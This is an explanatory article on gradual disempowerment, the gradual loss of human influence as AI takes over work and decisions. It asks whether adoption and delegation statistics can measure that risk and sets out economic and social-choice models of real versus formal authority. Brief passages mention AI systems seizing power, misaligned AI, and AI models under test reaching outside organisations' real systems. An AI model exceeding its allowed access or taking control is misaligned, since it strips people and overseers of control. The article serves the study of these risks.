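# AI adoption and delegation statistics as measures of gradual disempowerment risk

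## Gradual disempowerment, adoption and delegation

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over large social systems, such as the economy, the state and culture, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term to distinguish this risk from the two scenarios that dominate discussion of catastrophic AI risk: deliberate misuse, for example to make a biological weapon, and an abrupt seizure of power by AI systems with goals of their own. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either because it is a structural risk, which arises when many uses of a technology together change incentives and institutions, even if each use makes sense to the people who chose it.

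Survey organisations, AI companies and governments publish figures on how many people use AI and what they let it do. Whether these figures can show how far gradual disempowerment has gone depends on what each one counts, and everyday words like "use" and "automation" blur important differences.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies human preferences. They think that present economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned, but that nothing guarantees they will stay so. They use coffee to illustrate why large systems give people what they want. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee, although hardly any of the farmers, shippers and baristas have that person in mind. The coffee arrives because the buyer has money, and the buyer has money mainly because other people pay for the buyer's work.

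"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that two things keep institutions aligned with human interests. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting companies. Institutions also need human labour and thought to run, which ties them to human interests even when nobody is steering. The paper argues that this implicit tie matters more and is harder to notice, because no society has yet existed without it.

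By their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. The economy therefore depends on people both as workers and as consumers. If AI systems do the work instead, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their power as consumers shrinks with their wages unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Explicit controls such as strikes and boycotts also weaken, because employers can readily replace strikers and boycotters have little spending to withhold.

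Similarly, ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That set a rough limit on how harmful a successful ideology could become. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states depend on people for taxes, military service and the everyday compliance without which no government could collect revenue or keep order. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with "rentier states", which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government does not need a productive, taxpaying population to fund itself, and it can use the income to keep the elite and the army loyal. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit gave this as the reason oil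 states tend to be authoritarian. Taxes on AI profits could fund a government in the same way. AI could also reduce a state's dependence on people more than oil does, because a rentier state still has to staff its police, courts and ministries with people, and AI might replace many of them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people would let this happen because of competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI systems act with little oversight, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose chief executive doesn't want to dismiss the staff but whose competitor has just bought robots. Societal systems such as the economy and the state also affect each other, so a remedy in one can do damage in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay every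 citizen an income, it would ease the economic problem but gain leverage over citizens, who would depend on its payments instead of funding it.

All of this could happen while every AI system does what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would be enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which workers first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants. If the output of those teams differs systematically from what people alone would have produced, and the teams still win because they are faster, important work can drift away from human values while people are still employed to do it. The whole thesis has also been criticized, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which treats uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such scenarios share.

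### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure basic needs or basic freedoms.

In the economy, relative disempowerment would mean that labour's share of GDP falls towards zero while people live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income. Measured growth would be strong, but humans would make fewer and fewer of the decisions about what to produce. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy is very rich by standard measures.

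For the state, relative disempowerment means that elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, the state no longer needs its citizens and manages them as a nuisance. The cultural case relies on a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vigorous than ever, but who have little influence in the states around them.

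Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to detect, since the usual signs of trouble (falling incomes, shortages, unrest) may not appear. It is also not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper therefore treats the amount of influence people have at a given moment separately from the probability of losing it for good.

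### Adoption, delegation and dependence

Adoption means whether and how widely people or organisations use AI. A firm that reports in a survey that it uses AI counts as an adopter, whatever it uses AI for.

Delegation means having an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person otherwise would. Research definitions differ on what is transferred. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a transfer of authority to execute tasks on a user's behalf. (An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by sending messages or making payments.) In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind hold that delegation also assigns responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result.

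Dependence means that people could no longer manage without the system, because nobody available can do the task or even judge whether the system does it well.

AI adoption, delegation and disempowerment can occur years apart. Suppose a lending office handles 1,000 loan applications a year. At first, loan officers read each file and decide, then have an AI system draft the letter to the applicant. The office has adopted AI and delegated some writing, but people still make all 1,000 lending decisions. A year later, the system also reads the files and recommends decisions, which an officer accepts or rejects. Later still, the system grants and refuses loans itself, and the officers handle complaints. Finally, the last officers who have assessed applications without AI retire, leaving nobody in the office who could take the work back.

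A survey asking whether the office uses AI gets the same answer at all four stages. The number of decisions the system makes rises from zero to 1,000 when it starts granting loans and stays there through the retirements, even though the office's position changes a great deal.

The recommending stage is hard to classify. The officers officially make every decision, but their approval is a formality if they accept every recommendation within seconds instead of studying each file and often disagreeing with the system. This is the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual control over what is decided. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who come to accept automated suggestions without scrutiny may keep only nominal authority over the outcome.

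Two further distinctions help with cases like this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge how much work an AI system should do separately from who should have authority over consequential decisions, so a person may gladly hand over the work and still want the final say. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, separates authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). For example, two lending systems might have authority over loans up to the same limit, but one acts immediately while the other waits for an officer to click to approve.

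People usually come to depend on automation because they stop using the skills it replaces. Tomašev and colleagues cite an old problem from automation research, in which the machine handles the routine cases and leaves people the rare, difficult ones. People are then badly prepared for those cases because they no longer get practice from the routine ones. Junior staff lose the simple tasks that would have taught them the trade. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, made the same point to CBS News and asked what happens when something goes wrong and no human remains who can fix it.

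The lending office went through its stages in order, but real organisations need not. Officers who approve recommendations without reading them for five years may lose their skill before the office formally delegates any decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so dependence could even begin before the technology arrives. An office can also let a system make every decision while its staff stay in practice by working through a sample of files by hand each month.

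The sampling preserves reversibility, meaning whether people could take back a delegated function and how much money, effort and time that would take. Tomašev and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether anyone can undo the effects of a particular task. In their sense, a drafted email is reversible, unlike a completed financial trade. The lending office may be unable to recall a loan it has paid out but still able to put its officers back in charge within days.

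*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A town depends on its waterworks, for example, but its voters may still decide who runs them and what the water costs.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long distinguished hazards from the exposure and vulnerability that allow them to cause harm. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations' PreventionWeb site, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, production and other assets in places where the hazard can strike. Vulnerability is the set of characteristics that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. When a river floods, the flood is the hazard, the houses on the flood plain are the exposure, and thin walls and the lack of a warning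 system are part of the vulnerability.

Risk can therefore rise while the hazard stays the same. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) gives the example of geomagnetic storms, which have always occurred but pose a far greater risk now that societies rely on vulnerable electricity and telecommunications networks.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published as a paper in 2018, carry this scheme over to existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. They write it as a product:

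Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula is schematic, since none of the three terms has an agreed unit. It still implies that the risk is zero if any factor is zero, and that a moderate hazard can produce a large risk when the other two factors are high. Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards, such as asteroids or superintelligent machines, and has neglected the slow, undramatic weakening of institutions that could also lead to existential catastrophe.

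In the lending office, the hazard might be a flaw that makes the system reject sound applicants. Exposure is the number of applications and the amount of money that pass through the system. Vulnerability is whatever lets the flaw do more damage, such as having no appeal procedure or no officer who would notice the pattern. Gradual disempowerment fits this scheme less easily because no hazard arrives from outside, as the flood does.

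### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to warn of, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. The distinction is standard in workplace safety, and *Leading Indicators*, a guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), urges employers to use both kinds. Injury and fatality rates are lagging indicators because they record what has already happened. OSHA describes leading indicators as preventive measures that can reveal problems in a safety programme. The share of machines that a factory inspects on schedule could be one, since missed inspections can show up months before an injury.

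A measure leads or lags only in relation to a particular event. Loan defaults at the lending office lag behind bad lending decisions, perhaps by years, but they come before the bank's failure, if it fails. People usually class AI adoption figures as lagging because organisations take up AI some time after it becomes capable of the work. That lag behind capability does not show whether adoption comes before or after a loss of human influence.

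In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires a working loop of sensing the surroundings, deciding, intervening and sensing again, and they list lagging indicators as one way the sensing can fail. When indicators lag, the people in charge may reason well and act firmly but still respond to a situation that has passed.

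A government or charitable foundation may have to divide its AI safety budget between technical research on the behaviour of individual AI systems, laws that reserve certain decisions for people, and training that maintains human skills. These strategies take years to have an effect. With a measure that changes early, the funder could see which problem is growing while there is still time to change the allocation.

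Delay is especially harmful with gradual disempowerment because it reduces the leverage of the voters, workers and officials who would have to correct it. They also can't count on an alarming event to prompt them. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that there may be no clear, dramatic moment at which people lose their agency, since each decision to delegate can be reasonable even if the accumulation is not. He would instead watch trends over time, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise call for measures of human influence in each of the systems they discuss.

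Early measures produce some false alarms because they change before harm is certain. A funder who acts on every change will spend money on problems that would have gone away. Missed inspections are a useful warning sign for a factory manager only because they tend to precede injuries, a link that safety managers can check against years of accident records. There are no such records for checking whether an early measure predicts the permanent loss of human influence.

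## The argument that deployment is itself the hazard

Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk focus, with good reason, more on what models can do than on how many people use them. A model that could help make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as one malicious person has access to it, and the attack may be over before a survey finds that a tenth of firms use the model. The same is true of a model that can break into computer networks. In 2026, AI models under test reached the real systems of outside organisations, and nobody could have foreseen this from figures on customers or revenue.

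Economic figures lag even further behind. Reporting on a survey of chief financial officers, Fortune (2026) recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies now see potential in AI but lack the financial results to match. Adoption and revenue figures therefore do come too late to warn of misuse and sudden takeovers, because a developer could have found a dangerous capability by testing long before AI appeared in profits.

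### The counter-case

Gradual disempowerment works differently. A model that could do every job in a bank takes no work from the bank's staff while it sits unused on its developer's servers. The bank still needs its loan officers, who still earn wages and can still go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues locate the danger in AI taking people's places, which it can do only in use. The argument for watching deployment has four premises:

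1. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI displaces their participation.
2. AI displaces people when they hand functions over to it in actual use.
3. Observers can see the handover while it is happening.
4. The more people hand over, the less influence they keep.

If all four are true, the share of functions delegated to AI measures exposure directly. Hazard and exposure are the same thing here, unlike in a flood, because each function that passes to AI is part of the loss. Adoption figures could then give timely warning of gradual disempowerment, even if they come too late to warn of biological weapons.

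### Influence lost without displacement

Workers can lose power while keeping their jobs. Suppose an employer brings a price quote for an AI system to the annual wage talks, and the staff accept a pay cut to stop the purchase. Their bargaining power has fallen, but the share of work delegated to AI is still zero.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a related result in an economic model. In the model, a firm saves w − c on each task it automates, where w is the worker's wage and c is the cost of using AI instead. Firms automate too much because each keeps its own saving, while the workers it dismisses spend less at all firms. One objection is that the process corrects itself, because dismissed workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall until automation no longer saves money.

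In the paper's model, falling wages do slow automation, but they would have to fall close to the cost of AI to stop it. Say the wage starts at $30 an hour and AI costs $10, so the firm saves $20 by replacing a worker. Once the wage has dropped to $11, the firm saves only $1 and has little reason to replace anyone else. The remaining workers keep their jobs but earn barely more than the AI costs. A count of delegated tasks would level off just as workers' purchasing power collapsed. Automation still starts the collapse, because dismissed workers push wages down, but workers can lose far more than the number of automated tasks would suggest.

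People can also lose influence to other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered a survey over several rounds and could revise their views. One expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling the data they hold to a government that uses it for surveillance. Citizens would then find it harder to organise or protest, even if AI had replaced none of them. The same expert imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, which would increase the owners' influence.

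The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a general objection: most people might lose out, but it is hard to see how heads of state and the heads of leading AI companies would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may drive these down to subsistence level, because more computers can be built quickly, and governments can tax whatever is left. The post therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to think about two other risks, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than either of those.

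One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that large institutions do not work as if a few dozen people controlled them. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems also serve the institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose.

A clerk who has lost all bargaining power is in the same position no matter who gained it. But who gained it matters for the remedy, because breaking up a company helps only if the company holds the power. A delegation figure would be much more useful with a record of who owns and controls the AI systems.

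### Influence lost before the handover

The loss can also begin before deployment, when people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, report from a survey of executives that some companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. Of the 1,006 executives surveyed, 39% reported low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people, according to figures quoted in *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* reports that only 2% of organisations had made large cuts because of AI they had actually implemented. On these figures, large cuts in anticipation of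 AI were about ten times as common as large cuts after implementation.

The most prominent case is Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI but presented them as a bet on where the technology was heading. He also said that some of them corrected overhiring during the pandemic. This points to a weakness in the survey, which relied on the reasons executives gave. Tom's Hardware reports accusations that firms exaggerate AI's benefits to play down poor business results.

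The evidence on training is mixed. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that fear of automation discouraged students from entering software engineering and web development. Most students responded by learning more, for example by taking AI courses or considering graduate school. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that firms which revised their beliefs about automation became more likely to plan to invest in specialised digital skills and AI-related training. Such investment may still leave a gap in unaided skills, since a law firm that trains its juniors to use an AI research tool hasn't necessarily trained them to do the research without it.

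A firm that dismisses workers before AI can do their jobs can fairly easily reverse the decision, because the work still needs doing and it can hire again. Replacing a missing generation of trainees takes much longer. Course enrolments and junior vacancies could therefore show an early loss that delegation figures miss.

Influence can also shift without anyone formally handing over a decision. Someone who chooses which options reach a committee has agenda control, and can steer the outcome without a vote. *Who's in Charge?* found cases in which AI assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word, though the decisions formally remained the users' own.

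*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this for a person who consults an AI system that can only send messages. It defines the person's disempowerment at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is what the person could have attained without the adviser. E[V(t)] is the expected value of their actual behavior after taking advice, judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3.

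The model also measures how much of those original goals the person could still secure by their own choices, whatever the adviser told them. Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantee shrinks as the person's behaviour follows the advice more closely, leaving them with "goals intact and hands tied". With a benevolent adviser, the person might expect 12 instead of 7, which makes the index −2. By that measure the adviser has helped, but the person may be less able than before to do well if the advice turns bad.

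### Whether observers can see the handover

The bank can count the loans its lending system grants because the system records each one. A minister who asks a chatbot which clause to drop from a bill leaves no public record of asking. The company that runs the chatbot may store the conversation, but it can't tell from the text what the minister did next.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces might decline so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded authority. The paper suggests that methods such as time-series forecasting or long-term studies of the same organisations might reveal the trend before the worst effects, but says the field first needs a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It also repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing helpful augmentation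 of human abilities from harmful displacement, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measuring which interventions work.

The handover to AI is easy to observe in routine, high-volume decisions because software carries them out and leaves good records. Advice to ministers and generals is poorly recorded, so its handover is nearly invisible, even though a single piece of advice can matter more than a year of loan approvals. Statistics based on what is easy to count will therefore overrepresent routine decisions.

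### Whether delegation always costs influence

Even a complete record would not show whether people had lost anything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. In its example, everyone has AI write all their code. The delegated share of coding would be 100%, but people might have more say than before over what their software does, because they could get a program just by describing it.

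The post also gives an example of the reverse, in which someone receives a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons. They control everything but can't achieve what they intend. The post proposes asking how well people can predict what a system will do, and supplementing adoption figures with user interviews. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with a person prompting an image generator, who mostly chooses among the images it returns.

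An aircraft autopilot is a useful test because it does such a large share of the flying. If the pilots fly by hand for ten minutes of an eight-hour flight, the autopilot is in control for 98% of the time, but it hasn't taken 98% of the influence over the flight. The crew choose the route and altitude, can check on their instruments that the aircraft is keeping to them, and can switch the autopilot off. They may lose some skill at manual flying, which would weaken that last safeguard. If the autopilot also chose the destination, the figure would still be 98%, even though the crew would have lost the most important decision of the flight.

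With an index fund, the number of people who delegate matters more than what each one gives up. An investor who buys one lets a published rule choose all the shares, and can sell the fund at any time. This is nearly harmless when one investor does it. When millions do, a few fund managers acquire a large part of the votes in thousands of companies, though no investor set out to give them that power, because the manager usually casts the votes that come with the shares. The proportion of stock choices delegated is 100% for each investor, whether there are a hundred investors or a hundred million.

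Index funds also come up in the debate about whether people could live on investments once their labour is worth little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI systems could invest for their owners. In the comments, the paper's author replied that it is hard to buy a representative slice of an economy during a technological upheaval, and that property rights hold only while a state enforces them. Another commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers.

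The author also compared future shareholders to the British king. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. The present king has practically no say, although the authority still collects in his name, and shareholders might end up in the same position. A third commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. On either reading, formal ownership survived the loss of real authority, which is what matters for a statistic.

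*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might get more of what they want by delegating decisions to AI systems that truly serve them, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a middle position, arguing that delegation is routine and becomes an existential concern only where people permanently lose the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority.

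The premise that more handover means less influence is therefore not always true. It holds where people can no longer set the goals of the function, notice when it goes wrong or take it back. In Liu and colleagues' formula, these conditions count as vulnerability, and the delegated share counts as exposure. An autopilot has high exposure but, with a practised crew, low vulnerability. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that the share handed to AI indicates how much people stand to lose. How easily they could lose it has to be measured separately.

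### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disputes the assumption that a rising delegation figure will keep rising. He accuses gradual scenarios of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. He mainly criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down.

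Jedlička instead looks at social mechanisms, the recurrent causal processes through which people and institutions shape the adoption of a technology. One such mechanism is interpretation. If customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. People will likewise respond to what they think AI is doing to them, whether or not they are right.

Such beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He imagines two hostile blocs, people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have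 lost work or autonomy to it.

Institutions also make AI adoption uneven. Early choices can last for generations, as when the Gauge Act of 1846 set the width of British railway tracks. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy may each lead to patterns of AI use that differ from those in the United States. In private life, some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

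He coins the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, deployment or governance. This could happen before advanced AI arrives and might even prevent it from arriving.

The historical cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Lock-in can also make reversal harder once many organisations have built their routines around AI. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, resistance would also have to come before AI replaces the workers, police and soldiers whose refusal gives resistance its force. Jedlička doesn't claim to predict the outcome, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before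 unrest interrupts them.

His critique applies much more to extrapolating delegation than to measuring it. The share may stall, fall or differ greatly between countries, and a world average would hide that. He also borrows an idea from the historian Alex Roland that supports tracking deployment. Roland compares a new technology to a door. People decide whether to open it, by inventing the technology, and then whether to walk through, by adopting it. Adoption figures measure the second decision.

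### Acting in time

Even a direct measure of disempowerment can change too late if the response takes years. This is an objection to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues for postponing work on the problem because people may be able to respond to a gradual loss once they see it, and will understand it far better when it has begun.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a government wants to act before AI makes half of a country's lending decisions, and that it needs three years to pass a law and train staff. Suppose also that the delegated share p follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as it nears 100%:

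p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − T)))

If the share reaches 50% at date T and r is the growth rate, the share three years before T is 1 / (1 + e^(3r)). That is about 2.7% at a growth rate of 1.2 a year and about 23% at 0.4 a year. While the share is small, it more than triples each year at the faster rate and grows by about half at the slower one.

| Years left before 50% | Share at a rate of 1.2 | Share at a rate of 0.4 |
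|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 23% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

At a reading of 23%, the government has three years in the slow case and one year in the fast case. It therefore needs to know how fast the figure is rising as well as its current level, and that takes at least two readings.

Early readings are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. In the fast case, the share is 0.8% four years before the halfway point and 2.7% a year later. If each survey can be wrong by one percentage point, the true shares might have been 1.8% and 1.7%, which would mean no growth. And if results take a year to publish, any warning has to rest on the 0.8% reading, which a few pilot projects could account for entirely.

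The curve is also a simplification. Resistance could flatten it, some decisions may never pass to AI, and nobody knows whether 50% or any other share marks a point of no return. While the delegated share is this low, the government would learn more about future growth from what new models can do and what they cost than from the share itself.

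## Formal models of who decides

Calculating the share of decisions that AI makes requires determining who made each one. A lending system that grants loans by itself clearly makes the decision, but it is hard to say who decides when a loan officer signs whatever the system recommends. Economists encountered the same problem in companies long before AI, because managers also sign many things they haven't studied.

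### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why someone with formal authority over a decision may lack real authority over it. A country's president, for example, has formal authority over the executive branch but really controls only a few of its decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates. The superior's investigation succeeds with probability E and the subordinate's with probability e. Success reveals what every project is worth, and failure reveals nothing.

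A superior who knows what the projects are worth picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. A superior who doesn't know accepts the proposal. Some projects are bad enough to make a blind choice worse, and the subordinate's favourite is on average worth something to the superior too. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the matter whenever the subordinate knows and the superior does not:

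Probability that the subordinate decides = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the superior is a loan officer with E = 0.1, and the subordinate is an AI system that always learns what it needs from the file, so e = 1. The system settles 90% of cases, though it has no formal right to settle any. Aghion and Tirole treat e = 1 only as a limit, since they assume that certainty takes too much effort to reach. At e = 0.8, the system settles 72% of cases and the officer 10%. In the other 18%, neither knows enough, and no loan goes out.

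The superior also chooses how hard to investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that the superior's best choice of E satisfies

(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

B is the value the superior gets from their favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value they can expect from the subordinate's favourite. g′(E) is the added burden of a little more checking. The superior checks less when the subordinate knows more or wants much the same things, because checking then brings less benefit.

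As an example with invented numbers, let B = 1 and let the burden of checking be g(E) = E², so that g′(E) = 2E. With a mediocre system (e = 0.6, α = 0.5), the officer chooses E = 0.35 and the system settles 39% of cases. With a much better one (e = 0.9, α = 0.9), E drops to about 0.1 and the system settles 81%. The officer's powers have not changed, but real authority has passed to the system because relying on it makes sense. The officer is also better off, with an expected gain, net of the burden of checking, of 0.82 instead of 0.42.

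Workload and deadlines have the same effect. If the officer supervises ten of the mediocre systems and the burden of checking depends on total effort, E for each system falls from 0.35 to 0.035, and each settles 58% of its cases. Aghion and Tirole also find that the superior investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent.

They see an advantage in overload, because subordinates who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. This doesn't obviously apply to software that reads every file anyway. With AI, the concern is that the human will make less effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give the final decision to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices may suit the organisation better, but the organisation may also need the person to put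 effort into learning about each case. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the person authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger to people falling asleep at the wheel.

Less effort by one person can also leave others knowing less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who study their own situation also add a little to the community's shared knowledge. When an AI recommendation replaces that studying, the community loses the contribution. E could then fall even for officers who still check their files, because they have less shared knowledge to draw on.

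Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how such a decline might become irreversible. They link human capability to delegation by assuming that learning requires both existing capability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Their model has a critical threshold for the loss of capability. They calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, which brings it closer to real data than a purely abstract model, but this is much weaker evidence than observing a field cross the threshold.

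Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that the main difficulty in testing their theory is measuring real authority. They suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions and whom people in the organisation court, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates.

Their own model shows why the count of overrulings is ambiguous. A superior overrules a proposal only when both sides know the projects and prefer different ones. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same project, so

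Override rate = E × e × (1 − α)

Suppose the system is always informed (e = 1) and an officer understands 10% of cases well enough to judge them (E = 0.1). If the officer agrees with the system in 80% of those cases, they override 2% of all its recommendations. An officer who studies every file and agrees 98% of the time also overrides 2%, but controls all of the decisions rather than a tenth of them. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may not propose what they expect the superior to reject, which lowers the rate further. To interpret an override rate, one therefore needs to know how many cases the officer understood well enough to decide differently.

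### Decisive coalitions

Groups such as boards, courts and parliaments make many important decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle the matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left.

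The three proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, how the power to settle matters is spread over possible groups), the size of the minimal coalitions, and their composition. In a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members can settle a matter, so each of the three possible pairs is a minimal coalition. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

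| AI members | All-human pairs | Mixed pairs | All-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In a three-member committee that decides by majority, any two members can pass a decision. If one member is an AI, people still hold two thirds of the seats, but only one of the three possible pairs is all human. If two members are AIs, they can pass any decision without the remaining person, who needs at least one of their votes to pass anything. The drop in the human share of seats therefore understates how much people lose the ability to decide without AI.

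Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Another pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If a committee of five shrinks to three because software now does the work of two members, a majority falls from three people to two and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. The coalitions are still all human, so the loss of human participation changes their size but not their composition. In the table, by contrast, the minimal size is two in every row and only the composition changes.

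These metrics describe who could decide, which can differ from who usually does. Suppose a person votes alongside two AI systems that vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. The systems disagree half the time, and the person then has the deciding vote. If both systems are copies of one model and always agree, the person never has the deciding vote, yet the minimal coalitions are the same. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly warns that if a few companies and models dominate, a few systems may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. A count of coalitions would need to treat copies of a model as nearly a single member.

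Whether an AI system should always count as a voter is also debatable. A vote-counting machine announces the winner of an election, but it has no power over the result as long as it counts correctly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models deployed AI systems as social choice functions, which are rules for turning people's preferences into a collective choice. On that view, a system could produce every decision and still leave people in control if their preferences determined those decisions. Whether to treat it as a voter or as a voting rule depends on how much the system itself determines the outcome.

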